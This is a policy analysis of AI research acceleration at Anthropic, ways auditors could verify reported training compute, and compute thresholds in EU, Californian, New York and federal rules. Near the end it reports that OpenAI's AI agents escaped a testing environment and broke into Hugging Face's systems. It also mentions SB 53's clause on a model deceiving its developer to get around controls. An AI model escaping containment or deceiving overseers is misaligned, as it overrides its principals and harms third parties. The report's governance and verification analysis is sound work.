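METR also used its access to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

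The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company crosses this threshold when capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic therefore needs its compute records to apply the rule, and an outsider needs them to check how it did so.

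METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. People who read only the public version would not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to that threshold.

### Whether research compute caused the acceleration

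METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover most of the compute a developer uses. In 2024, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. A company could speed up its research by running far more experiments, even if the compute used to train each released model grew no faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this probably happened. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt, in which R&D compute means mainly the compute used to test ideas:

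software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have more ideas to test, so each extra unit of compute is worth more to the company. If the price of compute stays constant, the company gains by buying more until its R&D compute has also grown K-fold. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the speed-up comes from AI and 45% from compute.

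Tadepalli split METR's 80% figure, attributing 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute, with 20% unexplained. Barlark, a news site written by an AI model, reports this result in *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026).

The same formula shows how much the growth of R&D compute affects the speed-up that AI must have given researchers.

| Speed-up in software progress | Rise in researcher productivity, R&D compute unchanged | Rise in researcher productivity, R&D compute rising equally |
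|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 3× | 7.4× | 3× |

If staff had become 12 times as productive and R&D compute had risen in proportion, software progress would be 12 times as fast, far more than the two to three times that Cotra infers from METR's finding. So either the staff polls greatly overstated the productivity gain, R&D compute rose much less than productivity, or the formula leaves out something important, such as good ideas becoming harder to find.

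The interviews give Tadepalli some support. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying they are limited only by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. METR, however, said it saw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the following 12 months. Tadepalli replies that this may be true because Anthropic can keep buying more compute.

Tadepalli's result depends on the price of compute. More chips for experiments have to be bought or taken from training or serving customers, and each further chip may cost the company more than the last. In his calculation, AI's share of the part caused by AI and compute together reaches 80% if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It would also reach 80% if Anthropic had moved its chips so slowly that it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds such a slow response implausible,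 because dividing up compute is among a frontier developer's most important regular decisions.

A greater weakness is that he infers how much R&D compute Anthropic added from how much it should have added. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing capacity grew almost sixfold during 2025, so Anthropic could have greatly expanded its experiments, but that total includes chips serving customers. R&D compute must also have grown faster after October 2025 than before to explain a change in pace, and year-end capacity figures cannot show whether it did.

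The disagreement may also be partly about how to assign credit. Tadepalli suggests that METR might have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments, because the extra compute became useful only once AI could write the code for them. That would be reasonable for someone asking whether the acceleration would have happened without AI. But a government considering a limit on R&D compute needs to know how much progress would slow if companies ran fewer experiments, so it needs a separate estimate of compute's contribution.

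### A late start in reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread that has continued since that year, offers an explanation in which AI assistance may have mattered little. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled its pace in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. When nostalgebraist separated the developers, that acceleration turned out to come from OpenAI, with no similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and this is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index without any internal models.

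Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If reasoning training had doubled everyone's pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the frontier would now be advancing four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic sped up simply because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year after OpenAI. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration.

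METR's compute finding does not rule this out. OpenAI's o1 gained a great deal from a comparatively small amount of reasoning training, and Anthropic could similarly have expanded reinforcement learning from a low starting point without much change in the growth of its total training compute. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow, which would fit a company that adopted the method late.

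Anthropic's published losses are evidence that reinforcement learning does not fully explain the faster progress, because pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect, also began falling faster. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 0.225 for the strongest internal model in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two models and 0.031 a year between the last two. The list has no model between February 2025 and April 2026, however, so it is unclear whether the change came in late 2025.

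### The figures that would decide between the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about records that Anthropic has and the public does not.

| Explanation | What the records would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI assistance with little extra compute | R&D compute grew no faster after October 2025, but researchers completed more useful experiments with it |
| AI assistance together with more R&D compute | R&D compute grew faster after October 2025, roughly in proportion to researchers' productivity |
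| Late arrival of reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning compute jumped in late 2025, and most of the extra gain in scores appeared after that stage of training |

The most useful figure would be Anthropic's monthly R&D compute from early 2024 onwards, excluding chips that serve customers and listing final training runs separately. A steady growth rate would largely refute Tadepalli's argument. A sharp rise in late 2025 would support it, although an analyst would still need the number of researchers and the price of compute to estimate its share.

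To test nostalgebraist's explanation, an analyst would need each model's pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, and its scores before and after reinforcement learning. If models with similar amounts of reinforcement learning kept improving faster after late 2025, the late arrival of reinforcement learning could not be the only cause. METR's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might also help, particularly if they separate pretraining gains from gains in later training.

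Anthropic could publish these series on a relative scale, with compute in March 2024 set to 1. OpenAI also used a relative scale in its GPT-4 report. Competitors would still learn when Anthropic changed its priorities.

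## How a reported figure could be verified

METR worked from compute records that Anthropic had made itself, and a developer that wanted to mislead could supply false but consistent records. Public statements are even harder to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims published by 12 model developers and could directly verify 21% using only the information released with them.

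Suppose a developer states that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor has three claims to check:

- **Amount:** a training run used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Identity:** that run produced the model the developer released.
- **Completeness:** the developer left out no other training that contributed to the model.

A developer that continued training an older model could accurately report the compute used in the latest run and still give a figure far too low for the model's total training. Verifying the compute used in a run requires different evidence from verifying that the figure includes all the runs that produced the model.

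| Check | What the auditor needs | Claims it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing parameters, tokens, chips and time | These numbers and the number format | Amount, weakly | In use |
| Logs, invoices and power records | The developer's records and its suppliers' bills | Amount | In limited use |
| Confirmation by a cloud provider | The provider's own usage records | Amount, and completeness for its own chips | Proposed |
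| Re-running parts of the training | Saved copies of the model, the data and the code | Amount and identity | Tested on small models |
| Chips that record their own use | New hardware that the developer cannot tamper with | Amount and identity | Proposed |
| Sensors outside the chips | Access to power or network cables | Completeness at known sites | Early tests |

### Checking that the numbers agree

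The easiest check is to compare the two standard calculations of training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the operation count and the chip-hours together imply a utilisation of 33%, which is normal for a large run. An implied utilisation of 5% or 95% would mean that at least one of the published numbers was wrong.

Smaller errors can pass this check. If a run achieved 50% utilisation and the developer left 40% of the tokens out of its report, the implied utilisation would be 30%, still within Epoch AI's usual range. A developer that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion would pass regardless of the amount, so the check is better at catching mistakes than deliberate misreporting.

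Pretraining loss could provide a stricter test. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, and an auditor could afford to repeat runs of that size with the developer's own methods to forecast the large model's loss at the reported compute. If the developer had secretly used ten times that compute, the part of the loss that further training can reduce would be about a third lower than forecast. The auditor would need the training code, the base model and some of the data, and the test would not cover compute used for reinforcement learning.

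### Logs, invoices and power records

Developers assign jobs to chips using a program called a scheduler, which logs when each job starts and stops. An auditor can use these logs to add up the chip-hours for a training run. Since the developer controls the logs, the auditor also needs records from other companies, such as electricity bills and invoices for rented chips.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips at Colossus 2 would take about 14 million chip-hours and 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming 40% utilisation. If the run used the whole site, it would last just over a day and be obvious in the power records. If it were spread over 100 days, it would account for only 1.3% of the electricity the site could use. Power records for a whole site therefore cannot confirm the size of one run among many, although they can show that the site was busy. Meters on individual groups of chips would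 be more useful.

Invoices help verify a reported figure only if they list the chips and the hours, because a total price, such as Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX, could cover very different numbers of chips.

A cloud provider can supply records, which the developer cannot edit, of how many chips the developer used and for how long. The provider may not know what the developer ran on them, so the auditor still has to convert chip time into FLOP. Google owns its chips, so an auditor has no outside provider to ask. Anthropic uses sites belonging to at least three companies, and an auditor would need records from all of them. A developer might also divide its work so that no single job looks large. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, concluded that cloud providers could probably recognise this.

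None of these records connects a training run to the released model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers make this connection with signed records. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the finished model file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The developer then signs a statement linking the hash to the training data, code, type of chip, logs, and start and end times. Anyone with the model file can confirm that the statement refers to that exact file, but the signature does not show that the statement is true.

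### Re-running parts of the training

Training changes a model's parameters through a long series of small updates. An auditor who has the code, the model from before an update and the data for that update can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. Repeating a random sample of updates takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

In *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking scientists' training runs, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and publishes hashes of the saved copies. An unpredictable random draw then selects the segments to re-run. Because the developer publishes the hashes before the draw, it cannot prepare just those segments or change the saved copies afterwards. *OVIG* (2026) works similarly but assumes that the auditors know the data schedule and training procedure in advance, which frontier developers keep secret.

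Earlier research shows why verification took time to become practical. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical check that relies on a model becoming briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on. An auditor can use saved copies of the model to estimate which data the developer used and when. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that this check does not reliably detect extra, undeclared data, which a developer that understated its compute would want to hide.

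Other researchers, including Garg and colleagues in 2023, worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Liu and Sharma consider these proofs usually too slow. A 2025 version took just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from 2024, explains that an honest developer could fail a check based on exact re-running, because different types of chip give slightly different results for the same training. It proposes training at higher numerical precision as part of the solution.

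Liu and Sharma's method records a small fingerprint of the model's parameters at every update, in a chain of signed entries, and re-runs a random 1% of updates during training. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The method detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough training data to meaningfully affect the model.

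If each update has a 1% chance of being re-run, the chance of catching at least one false update depends on how many there are:

| False updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 460 | 99% |

Re-running 300 randomly chosen updates from a run of 200,000 checks only 0.15% of them, but it is very good at finding cheating that is spread through the run. Random checks are likely to miss a single large false update, so an auditor would also want to re-run any update that changed the model unusually much.

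A complete, verified chain from a random starting point to the released parameters would be strong evidence of how much compute the training run used and that the run produced the released model. The auditor could count the updates and tokens and calculate the FLOP. But Liu and Sharma measured their method's slowdown on two chips over 100 million tokens, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP for their largest model, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is around 80 million times larger. The method also depends on a sealed record-keeping program that runs on the developer's own machines but that the developer cannot forge or modify. And the method certifies only the updates, so its total would omit the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

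### Records kept by the hardware

Auditors have to trust the developer's logs because present chips do not keep reliable records of their own work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. The counters could be kept in a protected part of a processor, but researchers have repeatedly broken such protections.

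*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip. Whenever the chip produced an intermediate result, this processor would attach a receipt recording how much computation had gone into it. The next chip would add its own computation to the receipt and pass it on. Adding up the receipts, without counting any computation twice, would give the total FLOP used to produce the final parameters. This is the only one of these methods that would measure training compute directly, but it requires new hardware, and developers already own or rent millions of chips without it.

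Sensors outside the chip can work with existing hardware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the current during the idle time and inference that the operator had declared, then used it to flag anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

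If that false alarm rate held for 100,000 chips with a sensor each, auditors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though they could reduce this by looking for alarms on many chips at once. Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail without any sign of a problem if the operator trains a model while the sensor is recording the supposedly permitted work. The sensor distinguishes kinds of work but does not measure total FLOP, so it is better suited to finding undeclared training than to checking a stated amount.

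*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting sensors on a cluster's network cables to record hashes of all data entering and leaving it. An auditor would then compare the hashes with the work the operator had declared. A match would provide evidence that the cluster had done no other work.

### Why completeness is the hardest claim

Evidence about one training run cannot show that the developer did no other training. To rule that out, an auditor needs a full list of the chips the developer could have used and an account of what each was doing. Lifland (2026) gives auditors two separate tasks in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*: confirming how the company used the compute they can see, and ruling out compute they cannot see.

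A hidden training run could use only a small share of a company's computing capacity. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have used just over 1% of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 if spread over 100 days. Auditors also cannot depend on finding every site from outside, since Epoch AI's directory probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying an agreement between rival countries, does not cover data centres unknown to the verifier, though it calls the problem "very important".

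A verified chain of updates would make a reported figure easier to check, because it would rule out hidden training of the released model's own parameters. But a larger teacher model might have written some of the training text, and the chain would not include the teacher's own training. The auditor would have to trace the source of the text and then decide, based on the accounting rules, whether the teacher's compute belongs in the total. If the teacher was another company's model, the developer may not know how much compute its training took.

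For these reasons, claims that compute is easy to verify usually concern something simpler than a reported figure. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. That is true of counting chips in a known building, but checking what those chips did is harder. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judges that the tools for checking this are not ready to deploy.

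### What different levels of audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can support. The levels cover safety and security in general, but compute records matter more at each higher level.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Undisclosed training runs | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
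|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about its training | Cannot detect | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2 | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Cannot detect | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and continuous monitoring | Can detect major runs if compute accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
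| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Can detect even fairly small runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. At AAL-4, auditors would dismantle samples of hardware to look for tampering, and employees could earn a reward for reporting compute that was unaccounted for. Insiders may be the best source on hidden training runs, since a large run needs engineers as well as chips.

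Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its access to compute records and staff. AAL-2 auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers use, but they would assume that the company was not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. The audits they recommend for now could therefore find careless errors in a compute figure but could not establish that it was complete.

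### Audited logs of all compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies account for all their compute, whatever they use it for. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving compute from improving capabilities to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the compute had been moved.

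Each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and owner. For research jobs, it would also log the code and datasets used and any other jobs or AI agents they started. AI systems and people would sort the jobs by whether they improved capabilities, and the company would convert the totals to a common unit and add an estimate for idle chips. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that were not capabilities research. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in a form that carries penalties for false statements, such as their financial disclosures.

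In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, while 7% sits idle. A report of these percentages would not include the training compute of any model. An auditor could calculate that from the underlying log only if the log also recorded which model each research job helped to produce. The fields Dean and Larsen list for research jobs do not include this.

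In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) concede that the basic version of their method would not withstand a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under such pressure. That figure is a projection for a proposed system and depends on those measures working. Their main concerns include compute obtained from outside the company and capabilities work labelled as something else. When they reposted the paper on their blog a day later, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

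If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it is small enough for the intended purpose of detecting changes such as a fall in capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%. But it is too large for checking whether a developer's figure for one model is complete. At Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, 6% of the compute available over 100 days would be almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times McCandlish's limit for most of the 2026 Claude models.

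## What the law requires developers to report

Most of these audits are proposals that a developer can turn down, but legal duties are binding. Several laws use training compute to decide which models and companies they cover. A developer can pass a compute threshold and take on every duty that follows without the public learning how much compute it used. European regulators can obtain the figure, but California's law does not require developers to report it even to the state.

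| Regime | Compute threshold | What developers must provide | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP for documentation, 10²⁵ for notification | Training compute, to the regulator | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety documents; incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Registration, published safety framework, incident reports | From January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation |
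| Illinois, SB 315 | Applies to large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US federal framework, 2026 | None published | Access to leading models before release | Voluntary |

### The European Union

Once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, this period begins when the model passes the threshold or when the developer knows that it will, so notification can come before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below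 the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

The Act also has a much lower threshold, which matters more for disclosure. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, images or video. Developers of such models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source models below the higher threshold are the main exception. If a company says its closed model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the AI Office can therefore ask for the records behind that number.

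The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a standard documentation form with fields for training compute, training time and the method of measurement. Developers fill in the compute field for regulators, not for the companies that build products on the model. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the form. The Act's documentation duty still applies to both companies.

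The EU AI Act counts all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate some of its training text, the EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the Act's threshold. Under the American executive order of 2023, which Epoch AI says left out synthetic data, the total would have been 9 × 10²⁴.

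The guidelines let developers calculate training compute by either standard method, from operations or from chip time. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

Secrecy about training compute also creates a problem for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company generally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is a tenth of the limit that would apply if the company knew the figure.

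The public gets much less information than the regulator. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a listing doesn't reveal a model's training compute, which could be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a hundred times as much. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

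### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model trained in two stages can therefore exceed the threshold even if neither stage does so alone. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

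A developer's duties depend on its training compute and revenue. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law.

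Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used to train a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify what they say. But the law does not give the state a compute figure to verify. The developer decides privately whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, and if it decides the model does not, it has nothing to file.

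A law can also cover a company but not most of its models. If training Claude Mythos Preview took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under SB 53. But the duty to publish a transparency report at release applies only to frontier models, so it would not apply to Claude models below that threshold. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its main models anyway, so readers can't infer from them whether a model is above the threshold.

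California's Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Anthropic's reported spending on compute in the first half of 2026 averaged roughly $1 million every half hour.

New York adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers can already register. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and California laws with Illinois's SB 315 as measures built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require large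 developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls a first for a state. An auditor checking whether a company has applied the law to the right models would have reason to ask for compute records.

### Federal rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to giving American regulators regular information about training runs. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, security and safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 50,000 H100s, also had to report them. The government could have compared what a developer said about its models with the developer's computing capacity.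 In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

President Trump's order of June 2026 centres on a voluntary 30-day review of leading models, according to Digital Applied (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works as one in practice, because the government used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether companies give the government compute figures as part of the review.

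Congress may also override the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet introduced, that would block state rules on AI model development for three years.

### Showing that a developer left a model out

Rijo writes that legislators favour compute because it is "easy to count and hard to fake". That may be true for a regulator with access to the developer's records. An outsider who suspects a model is over a threshold usually has only an estimate, and its range often includes the threshold.

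Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on both sides of California's threshold, as does Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4. If OpenAI released GPT-4.5 today and said that SB 53 did not apply, nobody could disprove this from public evidence. Both models are clearly above the EU's threshold, but in mid-2025 Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 others as exceeding it.

European regulators can settle such cases by requesting documents, and a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that the office may have missed. In California, the most likely source of information is an employee. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue employers that retaliate against them, but they can obtain only court orders and legal fees.

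Cloud companies' records would be a more independent source. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties on those companies too, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers.

### Whether thresholds pick out the right models

A threshold is useful if the models above it are the ones that most need testing. Estimates of training compute for some well-known models suggest that 10²⁶ FLOP is a poor threshold and that 10²⁵ is better but imperfect.

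| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3–4.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5, if reinforcement learning was modest | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, middle hardware estimate | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

On these figures, a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which is more capable. That example is uncertain, because heavy reinforcement learning could have put GPT-5 above the threshold too. There is better data for the case against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because DeepSeek published the inputs needed to estimate V3's training compute. V3's benchmark scores were close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the EU's threshold covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not V3, which anybody can download.

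As methods improve, a growing number of capable models will fall below any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, lowering the threshold tenfold would keep models of a given capability covered for only about one more year. If efficiency improves threefold each year, it would keep them covered for about two.

Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that 235 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow if they wanted to single out the few most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve if they wanted to cover every model that could help build a weapon.

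A missed model is a more serious problem for agreements that would limit training than for rules that trigger tests. backslashN worries about proposed international deals that rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, about 15,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and 1,500 could perform 10²⁵. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors could easily overlook a cluster of either size. Vladimir Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which could still be well above 10²⁶ FLOP.

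### Anthropic's case for a lower threshold

Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that American law should cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who have either more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capability.

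Without the size test, the compute threshold would cover start-ups that could not afford the required testing and reports, because 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer expensive. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, that much compute would cost about $7 million with 8-bit numbers or $14 million with 16-bit numbers.

Sam McCandlish renewed the argument in December, when he disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were below 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish now thinks that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently, but he acknowledges that this comparison is a guess because he cannot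 see other companies' training data.

McCandlish's example of a missed case is weaker than his evidence about Claude. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold.

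*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points instead to SB 53's narrow definition of "critical safety incidents", the only incidents developers must report. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside testing and only if this significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. If this is right, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in even with a threshold of 10²⁵. Both the threshold and the definition may have exempted OpenAI from reporting, but outsiders cannot check McCandlish's explanation because OpenAI doesn't publish the compute of its models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, later asked the state to strengthen it.

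Anthropic's proposal would bring more models under the law, but it does not include compute in its list of what developers should publish. Outside evaluators would see unredacted risk reports but could not disclose confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size".

California is already considering a lower compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for mandatory standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that build on them. AB 1 would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and place outside evaluators inside companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). SB 27 would limit the share of compute that a developer can spend on AI research and development. The state could not enforce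 that limit without records of all of a developer's compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds generally accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer examination, and having a way to update it. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind make a similar case. Compute can serve as a filter because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the same measure applies to every company.

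The strongest reason for using a compute threshold is timing. A developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before there is a model to test. SB 53 can therefore cover anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, as the National Law Review notes. A regulator with advance notice can prepare tests and ask about security while the model is still in training. A threshold based only on capability would take effect after someone had built and tested the model, and a developer that did little testing might never discover that the law applied.

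A filter of this kind should be set low, because a dangerous model that it leaves out may never be tested, whereas an evaluator can test a harmless model that it includes and then require nothing more. This favours a threshold of 10²⁵ over 10²⁶, provided that the first round of duties is light. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers, which is few enough to examine.

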